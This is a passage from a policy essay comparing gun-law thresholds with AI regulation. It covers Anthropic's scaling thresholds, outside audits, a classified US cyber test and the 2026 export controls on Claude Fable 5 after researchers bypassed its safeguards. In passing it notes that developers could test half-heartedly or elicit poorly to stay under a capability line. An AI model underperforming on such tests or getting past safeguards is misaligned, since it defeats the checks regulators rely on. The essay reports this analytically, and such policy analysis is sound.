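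Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but the real-world effect still has to be estimated from the count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day to its software as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic assumptions to estimate the effect on researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In every version of his model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, Anthropic's threshold is about the rate of progress, which may rise less than researchers' output because they may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

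The biological tests have a similar gap between a good plan and a working weapon. No company can resolve this by observation, as Anthropic can when it waits a few months to see whether its research has sped up, because that would mean releasing an unprotected model and counting the attacks.

### Safety margins

One way to allow for unreliable measurements is to act before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's original buffer was meant to leave room for a model with six times the effective compute of the one tested. In 2024 the company conceded that its tests in one area had not been designed to test for this margin, and that no current technique could predict it with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead. Google DeepMind uses "early warning" tests, with an alert set below the threshold.

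A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the likely errors. An engineer can design a bridge to carry three times its expected load because she knows roughly how strong steel is. Nobody knows how much the next training run or a clever user's prompt will change a model's score, so the size of the margin is a guess. The Claude Opus 4 rule suited this uncertainty better than a numerical threshold could have, because it depended only on whether the company could still make a convincing case for safety, though its weakness is that the company itself judges whether the case is convincing.

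### Who applies the test

Brundage and colleagues object to companies "checking their own homework", which has a poor record in other industries. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated safety officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company also wrote the thresholds and can change them. It revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, four months before announcing that it had met that threshold.

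There is no sign that Anthropic made those changes to escape its own rule. The July revision made the threshold harder to meet, and the company still declared the threshold met, in a document meant for investors. But a company under more commercial pressure could make similar changes for worse reasons. Michael Cargill could challenge the ATF's reinterpretation of the machine gun definition in court, and Congress could have overruled it. The public has no such remedy when a company changes a voluntary policy.

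The companies' main answer is outside review. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free use of the company's models. Other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also given METR access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's policy requires that formal reviewers have no financial interest in the company and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, approve the choice of reviewers.

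These reviewers have found real faults, which is good evidence that their reviews are more than a formality. But their access depends on the company's permission. Anthropic had the right to block publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) or delete any part of it, but did neither. It did delete material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing it could make the danger worse, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

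Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. They place the best current practice in AI at the first level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not think the third and fourth levels are feasible yet. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and audit findings to expire when the system has changed too much for the findings to remain valid.

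Anthropic says that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. If these third parties had authority over every leading developer, Anthropic's stated reason for giving up its promise to pause would no longer apply, because a careful developer would not be pausing alone.

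## June 2026: an order against two named AI models and a classified capability test

In June 2026 the US government began to make some of the decisions that AI companies had previously made themselves. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified test of what AI models can do. Ten days later, seven weeks before the test was due, the Commerce Department restricted two models by name.

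Officials were worried about hacking in both cases. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model has found thousands of these flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

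### A classified threshold

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute figure, no list of products and no description of what a covered model can do.

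The departments also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days.

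The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the government does not necessarily want to keep these models off the market. A model that can find security flaws can help both defenders and attackers, and the order is meant to give defenders a head start.

Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created one without a new or existing statute authorising it, and the order cites none. A developer that ignores the framework therefore breaks no rule in the order.

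A developer can compare its training compute with California's limit, but it cannot compare a model with a classified threshold, so it has to ask whether the model is covered. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. The engineers who decide how to train a model may therefore not be allowed to know the limit it could cross.

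There are good reasons to keep the questions in a hacking test secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and hostile governments could learn which attacks American officials fear most. These reasons apply much less to the threshold. OpenAI describes its cyberattack threshold in public without having to publish its tests, and the NSA could do the same.

If a criminal law had a secret threshold, courts would surely strike it down for failing to give people notice, as the Sixth Circuit did with Columbus's list of guns. The framework carries no penalties, so the notice requirement does not protect developers here. The order also says it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

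The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that this leaves nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, review the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money, though another reviewer would take time. The NSA has no model to sell, so its conflict of interest is smaller than that of a company applying its own safety policy. An independent reviewer would still be useful, because an agency can choose a bad test by mistake.

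### What officials built by August

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. They do not plan to publish it, although the order classifies only the testing process and its threshold. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean" the White House will broadcast them, the official said.

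Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. They told reporters that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

If these reports are right, the framework adds conditions that are not in the order. "State-of-the-art" is a moving standard, like the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. The NSA's threshold might be a fixed level of ability, and it is unclear how it fits with the "state-of-the-art" standard.

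The word "closed-source" has a larger effect, because it excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter. An open-weight model would not be covered even if it got the same score on the NSA's test as a covered closed model. Yet a review before release would be more valuable for the open-weight model, because nobody can recall it once people have copied it, while a developer can still switch off a closed model after release.

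The exclusion makes more sense for Chinese developers, who release many of the best open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". But the exclusion also covers American companies that might have cooperated. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models.

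Some smaller American developers see the exclusion as a disadvantage. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that they fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they could submit a model. A voluntary test can therefore still affect competition.

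During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Nolan points out that earlier proposals often overlooked companies' use of their own unreleased models. The limit on employees' access could matter a great deal for models that speed up AI research, since the company would partly lose its best research tool for a month. It also gives companies a reason to submit a model late, and officials have asked for models that are as close to release as possible.

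A review just before release can miss what happens afterwards. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using any threshold, public or classified, only as a first screen. Regulators would also test for dangerous abilities, look for important changes after training, and collect reports of incidents.

The NSA had a leading role in the testing. At the end of August, one of its senior officials said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

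### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

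At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company had to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

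Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter named "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Commerce had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

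The letter's legal basis was doubtful. One regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. It was also unclear whether anything had been exported, because a user abroad sends a question and gets an answer while the model stays on the company's computers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

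On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

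According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly says Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity and collaborate on future releases.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again before Fable. This suggests that officials were not judging the models only by what they can do, and may have cared mainly about who was using them. Anthropic knew each organisation with access to Mythos 5 but could not know Fable's hundreds of millions of users.

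### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side in public. By his account, as Rozenshtein reports it, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail, and the result was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Commerce used export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

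Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It called the finding narrow and said that nobody had shown it a case that led to harm and that the government had given its evidence only verbally. It said it knew of no method that would broadly defeat Fable 5's safeguards, although the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours looking for one. Anthropic argued that no company can make a model that resists every such attempt, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

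In both accounts, somebody got past a safeguard, but they differ on how much that person could then do. Later events somewhat favour Anthropic's account. The government accepted a targeted fix within three weeks, which would be odd if the whole set of safeguards had failed. But the fix came after the shutdown, and if Sacks is right that the company had earlier refused to make one, the pressure may have been useful.

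The order was poorly matched to the danger. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but shut out a British hospital's security team. Commerce also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the model, and Rozenshtein notes that they could include researchers needed to repair it. In practice, the shutdown stopped the American criminal too, but only because Anthropic couldn't follow the letter precisely. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the people the shutdown hurt were cyber defenders.

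### "Widely available from other models"

Anthropic's main argument was that the ability shown in the report was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5, and that defenders use it every day to keep systems safe. Gun owners make the same kind of argument under *Heller* when they say that a weapon is in common use for lawful purposes.

After the shutdown, Anthropic tested the claim and found that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could match what Fable 5 had done in the report, as could its own Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone can use those models, so the government could have repeated the tests. Anthropic had also said that other models needed no bypass to do these things.

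Anthropic's evidence is better on whether the ability is available elsewhere than on how many people use it. Justice Alito could cite 200,000 owners of stun guns, but Anthropic gave no figure for how many defenders or attackers use this ability. It showed that someone turned away by Fable 5 could go elsewhere. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company, so foreigners could get the same help from a supplier that Commerce cannot shut down. So for the ability in the report, the export control probably achieved very little.

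But the claim covers only what the researchers got out of the model. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so it had that ability behind its safeguards. Even if other models can do what the researchers got Fable 5 to do, the government will want to know whether they could have got the stronger ability out of it too.

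Anthropic says he could not have, and the testers' failure to find a broader method is good evidence for that, though like a low score on an ability test, it is not proof. The argument from wide availability does not work at all for Mythos 5, because Anthropic itself says the model has no equal.

Applied as a general rule, the argument could also let small increases in capability add up. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the seriousness of safeguard failures. One of its four criteria, "capability gain", compares what a user obtains with what existing tools, including weaker AI models, offer. Suppose each new model is 10 per cent more useful to an attacker than the best one available before it. Every company could say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the attacker would have about 2.6 times as much help (1.1^10). Breyer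 similarly worried that dangerous guns become harder to restrict as they spread.

In their safety policies, OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this for some dangers by comparing a model with what was available in a fixed year. Both kinds of comparison are reasonable, for different decisions. Today's tools are the right baseline for an emergency recall, because officials need to know what the recall would prevent. A fixed year is better for deciding which models need safeguards.

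The Harvard Law Review notes that export regulations exclude software that has been widely disseminated, and considers this a plausible argument for Anthropic. The exception depends on how widely the software itself has spread, not on whether rivals have similar abilities. It would still have put Commerce in a difficult position, because if access to a model counts as exporting it, Anthropic had arguably disseminated Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and if access does not count, there was no export to control. Commerce might have answered that selling access on conditions is not dissemination.

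### Can an order name two products?

The Columbus city council banned one company's rifle and left seven other companies free to sell identical ones. Commerce seems to have done something similar, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Unlike the Columbus ordinance, Commerce's letter was clear about which products it covered.

The best defence of the letter is that it worked like a product recall. A carmaker recalls a model with faulty brakes even if other cars go just as fast. Commerce could likewise say that it acted on a fault in the safeguards of Fable 5, an unusually capable model. It would then not matter that rival models had the ability described in the report.

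This defence works only if the fault gave people access to something they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic denies that it did, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary. The defence also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards. Commerce would have needed a separate reason to include that model, perhaps that some of the trusted users were foreign.

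A named order has practical advantages in an emergency. Commerce did not have to wait for the NSA's test or write a definition that covers every dangerous model and no harmless ones. A list is usually weak because a manufacturer can rename its product, but that matters less when officials can send another letter the same evening. They could also lift the controls after 18 days, whereas the 1994 assault weapons ban lasted ten years.

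When an order names specific models, officials can pick a company for the wrong reasons. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were still in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls and said they showed he had been right to throw the company out. Amazon's finding was real, and none of this proves that Commerce acted out of hostility. But nobody outside the government can rule out hostility without seeing the evidence.

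A general capability threshold should reduce this danger, because officials who restrict one model must treat every equally capable model the same way. If the threshold is secret, however, outsiders cannot check that they do. A company would not know whether the NSA had designated a competitor's model with the same score. Publishing a description of the threshold and the names of designated models would solve much of this problem without revealing the test.

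Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block a model, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants any such restriction to be temporary and open to court review, with mandatory disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule it.

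### Voluntary requests after the directive

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked it to do so, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The government had therefore also delayed a rival's new models by about 12 days without issuing an order.

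The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only", since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. It also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order of 2 June. Strictly, the controls did not contradict the order, because Trump wrote only that one section of it authorised no licensing, and he left the departments' existing legal powers alone. But the promise of no licensing is then much less valuable to a company, because if Commerce reads export law correctly, it can require a licence on the same day that the NSA invites the company to volunteer.

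Whether its reading is correct remains unknown. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from the law firm that represented the company, says it dropped the case once access returned. Like the 1939 case over Miller's shotgun, the suit ended before anyone had to present evidence, whether from Commerce about the danger or from Anthropic to prove that other models could do the same.

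## The five kinds of limit compared on the same examples

Between them, the rules for guns and AI use all five kinds of limit. The table compares how they work in practice.

| Kind of limit | What triggers it | Who decides | Evidence needed | How people evade it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named-category limit | A name or type on a list | Whoever writes the list | The product's label | Rename the product or sell a near-copy | Somebody adds a name |
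| Design-feature limit | Listed parts or technical features | Legislators choose the features and inspectors look for them | An inspection | Remove the listed parts and keep the rest | Legislators rewrite the list of features |
| Proxy threshold | A number, such as barrel length or training compute | Legislators set the number, and the maker often does the measuring | A tape measure or computing records | Stay just under the number, or get the same result another way | Legislators or an agency move the number |
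| Capability threshold | A test result | Whoever designs and runs the test | A test under fixed conditions | Test half-heartedly, or add the ability afterwards | Testers replace tests that have become too easy |
| Prevalence test | The number of owners, users or similar products | A court or regulator, which chooses what to count | Sales figures, surveys or rivals' test scores | Sell quickly, before anyone acts | The result changes by itself as people buy |

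A police officer can check a gun's name or pistol grip in seconds, while testing an AI model's hacking ability takes specialists and computers. But names and grips are also the easiest to change.

### Four weapons

The examples are a stun gun, an M-16, a rifle that its manufacturer altered to comply with the 1994 ban (such as Colt's Match Target), and the same altered rifle with a bump stock. For this comparison, all three rifles have 20-inch barrels, the list names the M-16 and the Colt AR-15, and the 1994 features test covers automatic rifles too. The capability threshold is 300 rounds a minute, a limit Congress could have chosen for machine guns. Under common use, "yes" means a government may ban the weapon.

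| Limit | Stun gun | M-16 | Altered rifle | Altered rifle with bump stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of two names | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two of the five 1994 features | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Barrel under 18 inches | No | No | No | No |
| 300 rounds a minute | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Common use | No | Yes | No | Depends what a judge counts |

The list and the features test both cover the AR-15 but miss the altered rifle, although the two rifles work in the same way. The features test might cover the rifle with a bump stock, but for a poor reason, since its rate of fire would not matter. That rifle still has its pistol grip, and it would have two listed features if a court decided that a sliding stock is a "telescoping" one.

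The limit on barrel length, meant for guns that are easy to hide, does not cover even the M-16. A ten-round limit on magazines would be a better proxy for the danger of rapid fire, because anyone firing the three rifles would have to reload more often.

Only the 300-round rate-of-fire limit clearly separates the M-16 and the rifle with a bump stock from the altered rifle. The 1934 machine gun definition covers only the M-16. But a capability threshold covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. A legislator who worries about a rifle's range and wounding power would object that the 300-round limit leaves out the altered rifle. The limit also doesn't address the danger Justice Spina saw in stun guns, which is abuse that leaves no marks.

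Common use protects the stun gun, at least by Justice Alito's count, and it protects the altered rifle if a judge counts it with other AR-style rifles. For the rifle with a bump stock, a judge could count all rifles, which are common, or only those with bump stocks, which are much less common. Whether common use protects the M-16 depends partly on the circularity Justice Breyer described.

### Four invented AI models

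The same comparison works for AI with four invented models:

- **A** took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and is weak at cyberattack.
- **B** took 8 × 10^24 operations and is strong at cyberattack. No other model can match it when it comes out.
- **C** is B under a new name.
- **D** has the same ability and training compute as B but comes out a year later, when ten rivals have caught up.

All four come with a tool for running code. The design-feature limit covers any model sold with such a tool. The proxy is the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and the capability threshold is a score of 60 per cent on a cyberattack test. The prevalence test restricts a model only if rivals do not already offer its cyber ability, the principle behind Anthropic's defence of Fable 5.

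| Limit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order naming B | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sold with a code tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | No | No | No |
| At least 60 per cent on the test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability not available from rivals | No | Yes | Yes, if B does not count as a rival | No |

If cyberattack is the danger, the compute threshold misclassifies all four examples. Moving the threshold would not help, because A used almost four times as much compute as B, so any threshold low enough to cover B also covers A. B's developer might have needed less compute because it distilled a larger model. The EU's procedures for exceptions and designations could correct these errors, provided the European Commission finds out what B can do. The American threshold of 10^26 covers none of the four.

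Officials who name B can add C if they notice that it is the same model. The rule about code tools covers A unnecessarily. B's developer could also avoid the rule by selling the model without the tool, and customers would then connect their own.

The capability threshold gives the right answer for all four, as long as the test is accurate and cyberattack is the only concern. A might still be good at designing pathogens.

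D is the difficult case for the prevalence test. Restricting D alone would achieve little, because attackers could use its rivals. Requiring safeguards on all eleven models could achieve a good deal, but the test exempts each one because the others exist. C raises a smaller version of the problem. Its developer could claim that its own model B already makes the ability available, so the rule would have to ignore a company's own models.

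It can also be hard to tell whether rivals match D. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing AI tests, analyses a public ranking of models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Two models with similar scores may be equally able, or the test may be too small to detect a difference.

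### A score three points below the line

The same uncertainty affects the capability threshold. Suppose a model scores 57 per cent on the cyberattack test, with a standard error of 3 points, roughly what a test of about 270 independent questions would give. This means that the score typically differs by about 3 points from the model's true ability, which is the score it would get on an endless supply of similar questions.

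The model is below the threshold of 60, but its true ability may not be. To find the chance that it is at or above the line, divide the distance to the line by the standard error, and look up the result on the normal curve:

(60 − 57) / 3 = 1

1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16

Φ(1) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point one standard error above its centre. This is about 84 per cent, so the chance that the model has reached the threshold is about 16 per cent. The method comes from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology on deciding whether a measured product meets its specification.

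The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal curve, that the testers knew little about the model's ability beforehand, and that nothing pushes all the scores in the same direction. The last assumption is the weakest for AI, because poor elicitation always lowers the score. If better prompts would have added 3 points, the best estimate is exactly 60 and the chance rises to 50 per cent.

The standard error may also be too small, because testers often ask a model the same question several times and the answers are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate the standard error for AI tests. According to *evalci*, which cites Miller, a standard error that allows for this dependence can be more than three times as large as one that doesn't. With a standard error of 9 points instead of 3, the model that scored 57 has a 37 per cent chance of being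 at or above the line.

### What a safety margin does to each error

A regulator can allow for this uncertainty by setting the score that triggers action above or below 60, while keeping the threshold for true ability at 60. The table gives the chance of a wrong decision for three models at different trigger scores, again with a standard error of 3 points.

| True ability | Possible error | Act at 60 | Act at 54 | Act at 66 |
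|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Restricting a model below the threshold | Under 0.1% | 9% | Almost 0 |
| 57 per cent | Restricting a model below the threshold | 16% | 84% | 0.1% |
| 62 per cent | Missing a model above the threshold | 25% | 0.4% | 91% |

If the regulator acts at 54, it will almost never miss the strongest model, but it will usually restrict a model whose true ability is 57. If it acts at 66, it will almost never restrict the weaker model, but it will usually miss the strongest one. Police also set their margin above the limit when they enforce speeding laws. In OIML's example, the limit is 100 kilometres an hour and the radar has a standard error of 2 per cent. An officer who wants to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver broke the limit needs a reading of about 107.

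The right margin depends on which mistake does more harm. A wrongly issued ticket punishes an innocent driver, while a driver who gets away with 103 does little damage. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that for dangerous AI abilities a miss does more harm than a false alarm. It recommends studies with at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. It also rejects the common habit of treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, and asks developers to show that the effect is below a limit they set in advance. By that standard a score of 57 is too high, because a developer would need a score of about 55 or less to be 95 per cent sure that a model is below 60.

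A better test reduces both errors at once. Four times as many independent questions would halve the standard error to 1.5 points, and the chance that the model that scored 57 has reached the line would fall from 16 to about 2 per cent. But extra questions would not correct for poor elicitation.

Tests of safeguards need similar care, because a perfect result can mislead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one dangerous request in 1,000. A test with 313 requests has a 73 per cent chance of finding no harmful answers. To get that chance below 5 per cent, testers need about 3,000 requests, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight public test sets in the study.

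A clean result on all 2,100 still supports the useful claim that the failure rate is probably below one in 701. That rate would allow as many as 1,400 harmful answers from a model that receives a million dangerous requests. The figure holds only if real attackers make the same sort of requests as the testers.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

A government can use more than one kind of limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 with 193 member states, combines lists of chemicals with a general ban. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the treaty.

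The ban depends on purpose. Article II of the treaty, in the text published by OPCW, calls a chemical toxic if its action on life processes can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. That is a limit based on capability, and it covers a huge number of ordinary products. All of them count as chemical weapons, along with the ingredients for making them, unless their owner intends them for one of four permitted purposes:

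- peaceful uses, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

The "types and quantities" must also fit the purpose, so inspectors can check more than the owner's stated intent. A laboratory might explain a few grams of a poison as medical research, but it could hardly explain several tonnes that way.

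The three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors check. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the poison ricin, are the most dangerous and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have more uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals in such quantities, and the controls on them are lighter.

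Chlorine is on none of the lists. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the negotiators did not expect anyone to use it as a weapon again, and that industry handles more than 55 million tonnes a year, far too much to inspect. Wide use is a reason to inspect a chemical less, but it does not make the chemical lawful as a weapon, so anyone who releases chlorine to kill people is still using a chemical weapon.

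The general ban also applies while the lists are being updated. In 2018, attackers used Novichok, a Soviet nerve agent, to try to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Novichok was not on a schedule, but using it as a weapon already broke the treaty. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding it. Russia objected until the other states accepted its proposal to add further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. In November 2019, the member states agreed to add five families of chemicals, the first additions since 1997 (Chemistry World). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019).

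That procedure is quick for a treaty. Under *Article XV Amendments*, the OPCW's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and member states then have 90 days to object. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the notice of approval, so an uncontested change can take about a year. If a member state objects, the proposal goes to the full conference of member states. Amending the treaty itself is much harder, because a single vote against an amendment stops it.

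The general ban's weakness is that purpose is hard to prove and easy to dispute. The Trench notes that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the purpose test. Inspections help, as a comparison with biological weapons shows. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. But inspections don't guarantee compliance. Syria used chemical weapons, failed to comply with the OPCW's inspectors, and lost some of its rights under the treaty.

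Lists also leave gaps that AI may make easier to find. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a group of its scientific advisers, warns that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons fall outside current controls. AI tools that plan chemical reactions could also find ways to make nerve agents from unlisted ingredients. The advisers suggest the OPCW use the same tools to look for these "blind spots" first.

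### What an AI version would contain

An AI version would start with a ban on developing, supplying or using a model for certain purposes, such as breaking into computers without their owners' permission. It would name the permitted purposes, including research and testing one's own defences. The condition about types and quantities could become a condition about access. For example, a hospital's security team needs to scan the hospital's network, but it has no reason to run thousands of attacks against a power company.

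The lists would determine which developers must report to inspectors and take precautions, without defining what is banned. They could have three levels:

- Models above a compute threshold, such as A, would go on the lowest list, and their developers would have to report and test them.
- Models that reach a capability threshold, such as B, C and D, would need safeguards and checks on users.
- Models built for attack, with little peaceful use, would be confined to a few supervised laboratories.

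The OPCW's advisers describe similar precautions for AI chemistry tools: checking who users are and what they want the tool for, filtering out attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing for dangerous abilities before release.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a different AI version of the chemical treaty, with a global registry of computing hardware, quotas for chip production, compulsory declarations of data centres and an oversight body like the OPCW. That would let inspectors find large training runs. But if they looked only at computing hardware, they would focus mostly on A and might never examine B.

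B would be hard to find even with capability thresholds, because it used too little compute for the lowest list and people might not think to test it. The rules would need to require developers to report dangerous abilities in smaller models, and inspectors could test some of those models at random. Renaming C would make no difference. D and its ten rivals would all need safeguards, though regulators could simplify the paperwork for such a common kind of model, as the treaty does for chemicals on Schedule 3.

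The purpose test would probably add less protection for AI than it does for chemicals. Like a chlorine manufacturer, the developer of a general-purpose model has lawful purposes, so the ban would mainly apply to attackers and to anyone who builds or sells a model for crime. Many countries already punish hacking, so most of the new protection would have to come from the lists, which would need to change faster than the chemical schedules. An uncontested change to the schedules can take a year, and at the pace Ansari reports, the training compute of leading models grows about fourfold in that time. An AI agency might need the power to list a model immediately and hear the developer's objections afterwards.

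## Where the comparison between guns and AI fails

Seven differences limit what we can learn about AI from the weapons cases. One is that Americans have a constitutional right to keep and bear arms, but no court has recognised a comparable right to an AI model. An AI agency that could list a model first and hear objections afterwards would have far more freedom than Connecticut, which is still defending its rifle ban in the Supreme Court.

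### A right to arms but not to models

In *Miller* and *Heller*, the justices considered what a government may not ban, whereas AI thresholds mostly determine which developers have duties. A company whose model crosses California's compute threshold may still release it. If the company objected to its duties because millions of people use the model, its objection would be a policy argument, which legislators could ignore.

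The best reply is that developers and users may have other rights, above all freedom of speech under the First Amendment. Around 2000, two federal appeals courts considered export rules that required professors to get a licence before publishing encryption software. Both courts treated source code, the human-readable form of a program, as expression. One compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

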